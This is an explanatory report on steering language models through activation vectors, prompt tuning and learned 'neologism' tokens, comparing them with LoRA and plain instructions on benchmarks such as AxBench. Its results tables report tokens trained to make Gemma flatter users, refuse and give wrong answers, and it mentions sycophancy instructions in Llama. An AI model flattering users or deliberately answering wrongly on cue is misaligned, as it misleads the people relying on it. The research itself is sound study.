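# Learned tokens for steering a language model's internal representations

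## Tokens, activations and the directions that represent concepts

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. People usually steer a model by writing instructions, but the network receives these only as lists of numbers, which anyone with enough access can change directly. One way to do this is with a learned token. Developers add an entry to the model's vocabulary and train the numbers behind it until using the entry in a prompt produces a chosen behaviour, such as answering in German. The rest of the model stays unchanged. One such method, neologism learning, trains only the new word's numbers on example responses. Another approach leaves the input unchanged and adds a vector to the model's intermediate results. Comparing these two approaches with each other and with written instructions requires some knowledge of how the model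 processes text.

### From text to the residual stream

A token is a unit of text that the model processes, usually a word or part of a word. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each one with its number in that vocabulary. Common words tend to become one token and rare words several. The model then looks up each number in its embedding table, a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. That row is the token's embedding, the vector, or list of numbers, that represents the token at the model's input. The same token always gets the same embedding, so "bank" starts out as the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

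The layers of the network tell the two apart. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as the embedding and which every layer reads and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers pass information to one another through it. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis from ETH Zürich, writes one layer as two additions. With h for the vector at one position, and leaving out a rescaling step:

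h′ = h + attention(h and the vectors at earlier positions)

h (next layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. Because each step only adds, the vector after the last layer equals the embedding plus everything the layers added. Anything added to the stream stays there until a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. The model turns the final vector into a score for every vocabulary entry, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

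Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. An attention head computes a weight for each position it can attend to. It then projects the residual stream at each of those positions and adds the weighted sum of these projections to the stream at the current position. In a model that generates text from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The words "answer in German" at the top of a prompt can affect a word two hundred tokens later because attention brings information from the instruction to the later positions. A learned token in a prompt depends on the same mechanism. Its embedding enters at one position, each layer processes it there, and attention carries the results to later positions.

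Three kinds of token come up in this literature. A vocabulary token is an ordinary entry with a row in the embedding table. A special token also has a row, but it marks structure rather than representing text. For example, chat models put the user's message in a template whose special tokens mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A soft token is any trained vector fed to the model as input, whether or not it has a vocabulary entry. It can lie anywhere in the embedding space, even where there is no word. A learned token is a soft token with a vocabulary entry, so a person can type it.

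### The linear representation hypothesis

An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer and position; here it means the state of the residual stream. An activation direction is a direction in activation space along which a concept grows stronger or weaker. The idea goes back to word embeddings, where researchers found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Under the linear representation hypothesis, which extends this idea to language models, the concepts a model uses correspond to directions in its activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

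The linear representation hypothesis is still unproven, and Lee and colleagues argue that its usual form barely counts as a hypothesis. They distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version looks false. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the claim doesn't cover that feature. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise divides the hypothesis into a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

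Lee and colleagues recommend limiting each claim to one feature, in one model, at one place in the network, on one set of data. How the feature is defined can change the result. The survey describes a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers tried to recover the colour of the pieces with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. The probe distinguished black from white with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%, because the activations had a direction for whose piece it was, a slightly different concept from its colour.

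A probe can show that a concept is readable from an activation, but not that the model uses the concept to produce its output. To test whether the model uses it, which steering depends on, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes to match.

The language of the answer, this report's running example, is one of the better-supported cases of a concept represented by a direction. Lee and colleagues list English-to-French translation among the concepts for which researchers found a linear direction in Llama 2 7B, and *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives English versus French output as its example of a concept that a linear probe can measure. However, the theoretical results that Lee and colleagues review apply only to a model's last layer, while the experiments they collect mostly find that steering works best in the middle layers. Support for steering therefore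 comes from experiments on individual concepts in individual models.

### Building a steering vector by difference of means

If a concept is a direction, one can estimate the direction by comparing activations with and without the concept. Suppose that a model's activations had only two coordinates. Someone runs two questions through it, each with a German answer and with the same answer in English, and records the activation near the end of each answer:

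| | German answer | English answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Question 2 | (4, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Average | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

The steering vector is the average difference, v = (2, 0). Either pair alone would have given a vector with a positive or negative second coordinate, but that coordinate reflects the question rather than German, and averaging cancels it.

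To steer, one multiplies v by a number α, the steering strength, and adds the result to the residual stream while the model is generating:

h ← h + αv

With α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 4) becomes (1, 4) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (2, 4). This moves it towards German and leaves the second coordinate, which might represent something about the topic, unchanged. With α = −0.5, it would move the other way, to (0, 4). This example is simpler than a real model because the concept lies along a single coordinate. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged set of axes, so a real direction will usually run across many coordinates.

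Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, built each vector from a single pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Their method, Activation Addition, pads the prompts to the same length, runs both through the model and subtracts one's activations from the other's at one layer. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds it to the activations of the user's prompt at a chosen position. The method requires no training, so trying a new vector takes two passes through the model.

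Contrastive Activation Addition, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averages over many pairs, as in the table above. Their pairs are multiple-choice questions in which only the last letter differs: one copy ends with the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the answer that shows its opposite. For a dataset D of such questions, the vector at layer L is

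v = (1/|D|) × Σ [a(question, positive answer) − a(question, negative answer)]

where a is the activation at layer L, at the position of the answer letter. Keeping the rest of the prompt identical is meant to cancel everything except the behaviour, and using hundreds of varied pairs to average out the noise that a single pair leaves in. During generation Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Making one took them less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. How reliably such vectors work is a separate matter, and it varies with the behaviour.

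Akar used this method to compute a real German vector. He had first tried Turkish, but judged the models' knowledge of it too limited. The German pairs came from Dolly, a dataset of instructions and responses. Each positive example had both question and response in German, and each negative example was its English counterpart. He read the activations at the second-to-last token of the response and averaged the differences between the pairs, making a separate vector for each of four layers. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, he used layers 14, 18, 22 and 28.

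### Training the input of a frozen model

The other line of work goes back to 2021, when storing a separate fine-tuned copy of a large model for every task was becoming expensive. Two groups tried leaving the model frozen, with none of its existing parameters changed, and training what comes before the user's text. In prefix tuning, Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, trained a set of activations placed in front of the input at every layer, which amounted to about 0.1% of the model's parameters. Prompt tuning, from Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trains only embeddings at the input layer. In the notation of *LoPT* (2024), a later variant, the task is to find the soft tokens X that minimise

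Σ L(M([X; I]; θ), y)

where I is the embedded input, y the wanted output, L the loss, and θ the model's own parameters, which stay fixed.

A single learned token is the smallest case of this, and the two papers differ on whether it is enough. Li and Liang tested trained embeddings alone, without trained activations in the deeper layers, on turning restaurant data into sentences with GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters). On BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts, one embedding scored 48.1 and ten scored 62.2, against 69.7 for the full prefix. Lester and colleagues also found that most of their models needed more than one soft token, but their largest, T5-XXL (11 billion parameters), gave strong results on language-understanding tasks with just one. The tasks and architectures differ too much for a clean comparison between the papers. However, Lester and colleagues found that the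 largest model in a single family no longer needed a longer prompt, so size is the more likely explanation for the difference. This is encouraging for learned tokens, since most current models are at the larger end.

Some later methods returned to the deeper layers. P-Tuning v2, for example, puts soft tokens into all of them (*A Survey on Prompt Tuning*, 2025). *Efficient Prompting Methods for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that follow-up research then slowed because many large models were closed and outsiders could not access their parameters.

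### Three ways to call up a representation

Someone who wants German answers can ask for them in words, add the German vector to the activations, or train a token that means "answer in German". These three methods leave the existing model's weights unchanged, but they require very different access to the model. Turner and colleagues list two other places to intervene, the model's weights and the procedure that picks each output token.

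| Route | Access needed to prepare it | Access needed to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words | None | Text only |
| Steering vector | Reading activations on contrast examples | Changing activations during generation |
| Learned token | Running gradients back through the model and adding a row to the embedding table | Text only, once the row is in place |

A person using a model through a chat window can give it only words. As Akar notes, they can't use a steering vector, because that requires modifying the model's hidden states at every generation step. Whoever trains a learned token needs the model's parameters and embedding table, but after that anyone can type it, and the software that runs the model needs no special support for it.

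Adding a new token means training very few parameters. The configuration file on Hugging Face for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, gives a vector width of 4,096, so one new token adds 4,096 trained numbers. The Qwen team reports 8.2 billion parameters for the whole model, so the token increases the total by about one part in two million. Lester and colleagues report 20,480 parameters for five soft tokens in T5-XXL, which is also 4,096 per token.

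Those 4,096 numbers represent the new token only as input. Qwen3-8B uses a second table to score possible output tokens, and training the model to output the new token as well would mean training another 4,096 numbers in that table. According to its configuration file on Hugging Face, the smaller Qwen3-4B has a width of 2,560 and uses one table for both input and output, so training a token's input embedding also changes how likely the model is to output that token.

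A steering vector for one layer of Qwen3-8B also has 4,096 numbers. It is added partway through the network, at as many positions as the user likes, whereas the embedding enters before the first layer, at one position, and passes through every layer before it affects the answer. Activation matching is an attempt to convert a steering vector into an embedding by training the embedding to cause the same activations as the vector would.

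## The case for giving a concept its own learned token

Neologism learning needs only examples of the wanted behaviour, written as answers to ordinary questions, whereas activation matching needs a steering vector. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) introduced neologism learning as a small demonstration of a much larger claim, that people need new words to understand and control AI systems.

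### Concepts without a shared name

Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They picture human concepts (H) and machine concepts (M) as overlapping sets, each containing some concepts that the other lacks. They expect that even the apparently shared concepts would differ on close inspection. For example, a model's concept of good code may differ slightly from a programmer's, and its concept of positive sentiment may differ slightly from a reader's.

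They illustrate the premise with board games but don't try to prove it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the general idea behind the move is still unclear. Schut and colleagues showed that people can learn at least some unfamiliar machine concepts. They extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that strong players did not already have, then taught them to four top grandmasters.

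On this view, understanding a model is partly a communication problem, and one way a word helps is by setting a useful level of detail. A complete record of a network's calculations is too detailed to be useful, and a benchmark score is too coarse. The words that survive in a language tend to fall in between, whether fairly precise like "doomscroll" or loose like "vibe".

A new word also guards against wishful interpretation. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activation tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well. The familiar name makes it easy to assume that the unit represents sentiment as people understand it. Hewitt and colleagues prefer to write sentiment with a subscript M, as a reminder that this is a machine's concept and probably differs from the human one in unknown ways.

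Finally, a learned token can be combined with other words. If someone had a token for the answers a model rates as good, and those answers tended to be long, they could ask for one that was good in that sense but short. The main difference from prompt tuning, which puts soft tokens in front of every input, is that people choose when to type a learned token and what to write around it.

### Objections to the argument

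Hewitt and colleagues answer four opposing views. The most relevant to learned tokens is that existing language is enough, since a long description can always replace a missing word. They largely concede this but reply that long descriptions are clumsy. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This concession considerably narrows the case for a learned token to saving words and making a concept easier to reuse, so a token is worth training only for a concept that people need often.

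Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine understanding to widen once machines pass human ability, since people by definition don't yet know how to do what a superhuman system does. Others expect the gap to close by itself, because larger models trained on more data keep getting closer to human understanding. But Hewitt and colleagues also point to prompts in which changing one meaningless word drastically changes the response, and nobody can yet explain why.

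The remaining objections come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Some researchers hope for an exhaustive map of a model's features and circuits. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this is feasible for large models, and note that biologists have the full wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* but still don't understand the worm. Other researchers want explanations with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues reply that no level of detail is obviously the right one, since one could continue past circuits and code down to the atoms in the chip. A low-level description also might help people find human concepts in a machine, but it would not help them convey a new concept to it.

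None of these replies shows that a trained embedding is a good way to make the new words. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their position as independent of any implementation. Experiments are needed to determine whether embeddings work.

### Training a single embedding

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues developed the demonstration into a method and tested it more widely in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). Suppose someone wants a token for German answers and calls it ~german. The method has four steps.

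1. Add ~german to the tokenizer's vocabulary and a row for it to the embedding table. The model can now read the token. It cannot write it, because the possible outputs stay as they were.
2. Copy the embedding of an existing, unrelated word into the new row. Hewitt and colleagues used "accurate" for tokens about length and "single" for the rest. The token thus begins as an ordinary word that has nothing to do with German.
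3. Collect questions and add a request to each, as in "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~german answer." Pair each prompt with a chosen response, which is in German, and a rejected response, which is what the model would normally write.
4. Run the prompt and responses through the model, compute a loss, and send the gradient back through all the layers to the input. Then change only the new row.

The token ~german gets its meaning only from examples. Training adjusts its embedding to make the chosen responses more likely. Hewitt and colleagues connect this to the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, which holds that a word's meaning comes from the contexts in which it occurs. The token also picks up whatever else the chosen responses share. If all the German answers were also formal, ~german would probably mean "formal German".

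### The likelihood loss and APO-up

The simpler of the two losses they tried is the likelihood loss:

L = −log p(y_c | x)

Here x is the prompt containing the token, y_c is the chosen response, and p is the probability the model gives to the response with the current embedding. Lowering the loss, which does not use the rejected response, makes the chosen response more probable.

APO-up uses both. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for training models on pairs of better and worse responses. With y_r for the rejected response and p₀ for the model before training, when the new row still holds the neutral word's embedding, the loss is:

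L = −log σ(β [log(p(y_c | x) / p(y_r | x)) − log(p₀(y_c | x) / p₀(y_r | x))]) − log σ(β log(p(y_c | x) / p₀(y_c | x)))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. The part before the second "−log σ" is the DPO loss, which falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured from the start. The rest is an anchor, which falls only if the chosen response becomes more probable than it was at the start.

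Both papers by Hewitt and colleagues print a plus sign in front of the p₀ ratio, which is very likely a misprint. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced the APO family of losses in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They write DPO as the chosen response's change in log-probability minus the rejected response's change, and rearranging that gives the minus sign above. With a plus sign, a pair that the model already ranked correctly would have a low loss before training began. The position paper also describes the loss as relative to the original likelihood ratio, which fits only the minus sign.

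The anchor is included because DPO measures only a difference. The table below shows three invented cases with β = 0.2, the value in the position paper.

| Change in log-probability (chosen, rejected) | DPO loss | Anchor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (start of training) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| +10, −5 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| −10, −25 | 0.05 | 2.13 | 2.18 |

DPO alone gives the last two cases the same loss, though in one of them the model has become less likely to write the answer it is supposed to write. Hewitt and colleagues saw this in their early experiments, where both responses lost probability and the model's text became incoherent. Adding the anchor made training much more stable.

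D'Oosterlinck and colleagues warn that making the chosen response more likely helps only if that response is better than what the model already writes. This is rarely a problem for a learned token, because "better" here means showing the concept more strongly, and the developers wrote the chosen responses to do that.

### First tests on a small model

Hewitt and colleagues ran the position paper's experiments on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. In one, they replaced the word "Ensure" in "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words" with a learned token. On the test instructions, the original model never met this length requirement or a shorter one of 400–600 words. With the token, many more responses met them.

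Another token was trained to produce varied answers, then tested on guessing a number from 1 to 9, a task unlike its training data. Uniform random guessing has a 69% chance of hitting a given number within ten tries. Without the token, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its average chance was only about 20% even after a hundred tries. Adding the token raised that chance sharply.

Only one experiment tried to convey a model's concept to people. Gemma rated its own answers from 1 to 5, and Hewitt and colleagues trained a token on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. When asked for an "extremely [token]" answer, Gemma produced responses that it rated 3.8 on average, against 3.2 when asked for an "extremely not [token]" answer. Gemma tends to give a 4 regardless, so 3.8 is not a high score. The more informative result is that the negated request produced a refusal, and refusals were often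 the answers Gemma rated lowest. A person could learn something about the model's standards this way, but this is thin evidence for the model-to-human half of the argument, where new words are needed most.

### Seven simple concepts and five harder ones

For the larger study Hewitt and colleagues moved to Gemma-3-4B-IT. They took 700 questions from LIMA, a collection of varied instructions, and had a stronger model answer each one three times with an added instruction such as "Be as concise as possible". This gave 2,100 training instances per concept. They then tested each token on 100 other LIMA questions, and report the share of the gap that it closed:

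gap closed = (score with token − default score) / (training-data score − default score)

| Concept | Measure | Default | Training data | With token | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | Words | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 1,045.9 | 36% |
| Short text | Words | 787.1 | 90.1 | 54.0 | 105% |
| Single sentence | Sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | Share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% |
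| Flattery | Judge's score, 1–10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal | Judge's score, 1–10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
| Wrong answer | Judge's score, 1–10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

On average, the tokens closed 92% of the gap to their training data. A figure above 100% means the token overshot that data, as when the short answers came out at 54 words rather than 90. The token for long text fell short, and without it the average would be 101%. The model rather than the token may be the cause, because a detailed written instruction to be exhaustive closed only 39% of the same gap.

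The choice of loss mattered a lot for some concepts. With the likelihood loss, the average fell to 70%. The token for frequent "like" dropped from 103% to 30%, the flattery token dropped from 103% to 65%, and the long-text token had almost no effect, at 4%. The tokens for short text and single sentences worked about equally well with either loss, and the wrong-answer token did slightly better with the likelihood loss.

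These scores measure only how strongly a concept appears, so a flattering answer that ignored the question could still score well. A further test also checked the quality of the answers, using five concepts drawn at random from the text category of AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The concepts were references to islands, forms of the word "write", payments and salaries, streams, and images. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 2 on showing the concept, on fluency and on following the instruction. The total was the harmonic mean of the three scores, so a zero on any of them made the total zero.

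| Concept | With token | Training prompt in English | No concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 1.89 | 1.92 | 0.40 |
| "Write" | 1.78 | 1.76 | 0.00 |
| Payments | 1.54 | 1.72 | 0.12 |
| Streams | 1.91 | 1.89 | 0.01 |
| Images | 1.82 | 1.81 | 0.00 |

The token roughly matched the English prompt that had generated its training data on every concept except payments, where it did worst at following the instruction (1.56). So it did well on simple concepts without breaking the text. But all twelve concepts started out as English descriptions, so the results show only that an embedding can hold a concept people can already name. Whether it can hold one they can't name remains open. Hewitt and colleagues tried one harder case, a token for responses to which a Gemini model assigns higher probability, but they trained it jointly with two other tokens.

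A new word can also be introduced without training, by defining it in the prompt. Hewitt and colleagues gave Gemma ten training examples of a made-up word, each with an accepted and a rejected answer, and told it to use the word accordingly. Averaged over five of the seven concepts, this closed 46% of the gap, while the trained tokens closed about 100%. For frequent use of "like", it closed 13%. Larger models did far better with the same prompt: Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 96% and Gemini-2.5-Pro 86%. The advantage of training over examples may therefore be mostly limited to small models, though the prompt contained only ten examples, compared with 2,100 for training, and those examples take up space in every prompt.

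People also use words to identify things, which the standard recipe teaches poorly. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained tokens on two small Qwen models, then asked the models whether a given answer showed the token's concept and which of two answers showed more of it. Tokens trained only on "Give me a ... answer" failed this test in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and loss. Tokens trained on questions about the concept, such as naming it in an example or comparing two examples, passed on every model and concept, with one narrow miss among 18 runs. A token can apparently trigger a behaviour without giving the model a usable name for it. That may not matter for steering, but it does matter for the position paper's goal of a shared vocabulary.

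### Why embeddings grow, and the hinge loss

Hewitt and colleagues noticed that training could give the new embedding an unusually large norm, or length, and worried about how such a token would behave in general use. They don't explain the growth, but a possible cause is that each layer rescales its input vector to a standard size, which makes the embedding's direction matter much more than its length. Useful training steps therefore run mostly at right angles to the embedding. Every such step lengthens it, and neither loss contains anything that would shorten it again. For example, moving from (3, 0) to (3, 1) turns the vector by 18 degrees and increases its length from 3 to 3.16.

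A longer embedding can also lower the loss. Each layer adds its output to the embedding in the residual stream, and the longer the embedding is, the less these additions change the direction of the sum, so the trained direction persists through more layers. But the surrounding words may also have less influence on how the model processes the token, which would make it less like a word.

The remedy is a hinge loss, an extra penalty added to the training loss:

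0.1 × max(‖e‖ − 1, 0)

where ‖e‖ is the length of the embedding. Up to length 1 the penalty is zero. At length 3 it is 0.2, and it keeps rising in proportion. The embedding can still grow beyond 1, but only where doing so lowers the main loss by more than the penalty. A limit of 1 won't suit every model, since typical embedding lengths differ. Africa and Holmes set it to the median length in the model's vocabulary and square the excess.

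Hewitt and colleagues' original tokens had appeared in only one phrasing, so when they tested the hinge loss, they also trained tokens on several phrasings, some of them negated. This training ran for about ten times as many steps. The figures below are averages over five concepts.

| Training | "Give me a ... answer" | Other phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| One phrasing | 101% | 75% |
| Several phrasings | 94% | 96% |
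| Several phrasings and hinge loss | 106% | 105% |

Training on several phrasings made the tokens much more robust. The hinge loss appears to add about ten more points, but on the original phrasing nearly all of that gain comes from frequent "like", which rose from 62% to 116% while the average of the other four concepts barely moved. Africa and Holmes also found little effect. Removing the penalty changed their models' ability to recognise the concept by less than 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The hinge loss looks more like an easy precaution than a necessary part of the method.

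### What a frozen model guarantees

Training changes only the new row, and the model looks up that row only when the token appears, so a prompt without the token gives exactly the same output probabilities as before. Hewitt and colleagues present this as a guarantee. Ordinary fine-tuning lacks this guarantee because it changes weights the model uses for every prompt, so developers have to test for side effects.

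The guarantee holds only if the token is absent from the whole context and the model cannot write it. If a user types ~german once in a conversation, the model can still attend to it in later answers. In models with a shared input and output table, such as Qwen3-4B, the token's new row also adds a possible output, which takes a little probability from the others at every step. Hewitt and colleagues prevent this by setting the token's output score to minus infinity.

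Freezing the model's weights doesn't guarantee how it will behave when the token is present. A model that had answered questions correctly gave wrong answers once the prompt contained the wrong-answer token, even though its weights hadn't changed. The weaker instruction-following on payments suggests that a token can also affect more than the intended concept. Developers still have to test the token in the range of phrasings people are likely to use.

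### Comparison with LoRA

LoRA, the usual low-compute way to change a model's behaviour, keeps the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices that are added to them. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared LoRA with learned tokens on Mistral 7B Instruct. They trained one token, ~short, for answers under 50 words and another, ~kidmode, for answers that suit schoolchildren. For training, they used chosen and rejected responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to 1,030 LIMA questions, and they tested on 300 other questions.

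Park and colleagues trained the LoRA models on the same responses with the same APO-up loss, but left "Give me a ~short answer" out of the prompt because the models were meant to behave that way by default. They used rank-8 matrices in the attention layers and kept the other settings the same for both methods, including a learning rate of 0.0001.

| | Learned token | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 4,096 | 3,407,872 |
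| Minutes per epoch, short / child-friendly | 50 / 54 | 80 / 89 |
| Short answers: mean words (default 303.1, training data 41.2) | 53.0 | 346.3 |
| Short answers: gap closed | 95.5% | −16.5% |
| Child-friendly answers: score out of 10 (default 3.0, training data 7.5) | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Child-friendly answers: gap closed | 69.2% | 60.3% |

The token has 832 times fewer trained parameters, but training it takes only 37–39% less time. It sits at the start of the network, so each update still requires a gradient through every layer.

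LoRA's negative score on short answers is misleading because some of its responses repeated the same sentences until they hit the length limit, which raised the mean. The median was 75.5 words, equivalent to 87% of the gap, so LoRA had learned to be brief. On child-friendly answers, the two methods were only 0.4 points apart on a single judge's scale, with one training run each.

It is hard to tell from the learning rate alone whether the shared settings put LoRA at a disadvantage. Park and colleagues chose 0.0001 because it is normal for fine-tuning. Learned tokens usually get a much higher rate, such as the 0.02 in most of the position paper's experiments or the 0.001 that Africa and Holmes used. When Africa and Holmes lowered their rate to 0.0001, their tokens often became less consistent, so if anything, that setting should have hurt the token. But the repetition shows that something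 in the LoRA training went wrong, and a lower rate, fewer steps or a different β might have fixed it. LoRA probably needed the tuning more, because three million parameters inside the network can do damage that one input vector can't. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not search for the best LoRA settings and that this limits the comparison. Their results are good evidence that one embedding can come close to its training data on a simple concept like brevity, but weak evidence that it beats a well-tuned LoRA.

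Their other argument for tokens, which doesn't depend on tuning, is that users can choose when to use them. A model fine-tuned to give short answers gives them to everyone. Operators can switch off a LoRA, since the original weights are still there, but users have no say in that. With a learned token like ~short, users can ask for a short answer to one question and a normal answer in their next conversation.

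## The case for asking in plain words

Hewitt and colleagues produced their training data by giving a stronger model written instructions such as "Be as concise as possible". A user can type the same sentence instead of training a token. A written instruction requires no training examples or access to the model's parameters, and anyone can read and revise it. If a user asks for German and the answers are too formal, they can add "use informal language" and try again. Someone whose token happens to mean "formal German" first has to work that out from the answers.

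Instructions also carry over between models. The sentence "Answer in German" works in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, whereas a vector or embedding made for one has the wrong number of coordinates for the other. One model can also write instructions for another. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 write the prompts they tested on two Gemma models.

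### How an instruction changes activations

An instruction changes the model's activations too, and Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how. They had a model answer a question with an instruction in the prompt, then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction. For each answer token and layer, they computed

Δ = activation with the instruction − activation without it

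Since the answer is identical in both runs, any difference comes from the instruction.

The size of Δ varied a lot from token to token, so a constant steering vector could not reproduce it exactly. When Llama-3.2-3B followed an instruction to be sycophantic, Δ was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, and other models and traits showed the same pattern. This makes sense because not every word of a flattering answer is flattering. Ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every token, which is probably one reason it damages text more easily than an instruction does.

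### AxBench: 500 concepts and three scores

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark on which many later papers compare prompting with other steering methods. Its concepts come from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many directions, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Another language model had written a short label for each feature, along the lines of "terms related to apple trees". Wu and colleagues randomly sampled these labels to make four sets of 500 concepts, from layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

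Methods that need training use 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. For prompting, a language model turns the concept's label into an instruction, which goes before the user's request. The test uses ten ordinary requests per concept, five to choose the steering strength and five to measure the result.

The score is the same harmonic mean that Hewitt and colleagues used, of a judge's 0–2 ratings for showing the concept (C), following the request (I) and fluency (F):

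score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any of the three is 0

Suppose the user asks about income tax and the steered model replies with fluent sentences about apple trees. The response gets C = 2, I = 0 and F = 2. An ordinary average would be 1.33, which is higher than the 1.00 for a response that scores 1 on everything. The harmonic mean is 0, because any zero score makes it 0. A good answer that never mentions apple trees also gets 0. Raising a steering vector's strength usually makes the concept clearer and the answer worse, so the best score requires a compromise.

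| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank changes to activations) | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

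Prompting had the highest average, and its lead was much larger on the 9B model. The difference-of-means vector got about a quarter of prompting's score. Sparse autoencoders came last even though the concepts came from their own features.

The design favours prompting in one respect. The judge looks for whatever the label describes, and the instruction is based on the same label. If a label describes its feature badly, prompting is unaffected, but steering with the feature produces something the judge isn't looking for. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) makes the broader criticism that the concepts are often very fine-grained and the test requests weren't designed around them. On the other hand, steering benefits from a search for the best vector strength, while prompting has no such setting to tune.

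### How far better training narrowed the gap

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, suspected that the training objective was holding vectors back. Their alternative, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), uses pairs of responses to the same request, one with the concept (y_c) and one without (y). It trains the vector to do two jobs. Adding the vector should make y_c more likely than y, and removing its direction from the activations should do the reverse. The loss is

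L = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

Δ⁺ = β⁺ × log p(y_c | x, vector added) / |y_c| − log p(y | x, vector added) / |y|

Δ⁻ = β⁻ × log p(y | x, direction removed) / |y| − log p(y_c | x, direction removed) / |y_c|

Here x is the request, and |y| is the number of tokens in y, so each term is an average per token. The weight β⁺ is the larger of 1 and log p(y | x) − log p(y_c | x), computed under the unsteered model, and β⁻ swaps the two responses. A response that is very unlikely under that model, such as an answer about programming that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, therefore gets more weight.

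BiPO, an earlier preference method, instead measured progress relative to the original model, much as DPO does. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this limits the vector, because steering often aims for responses the original model would rarely give. On the 9B model's layer-20 concepts, a BiPO vector scored 0.217 and a RePS vector scored 0.892.

The RePS vector averaged 0.720 over the four AxBench sets, closing about half the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting. Much of this gain seems to have come from other changes, such as varying the steering strength during training, because a vector trained with those changes but an ordinary likelihood loss averaged 0.650. The RePS vector beat prompting on one of the two 2B sets, but prompting scored higher on every larger model. On Gemma-3-27B, with a smaller set of 100 concepts, prompting scored 1.547 and the vector 1.269. On all six sets, prompting was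 also better at keeping a concept out of the answers.

### Whether prompting still comes first

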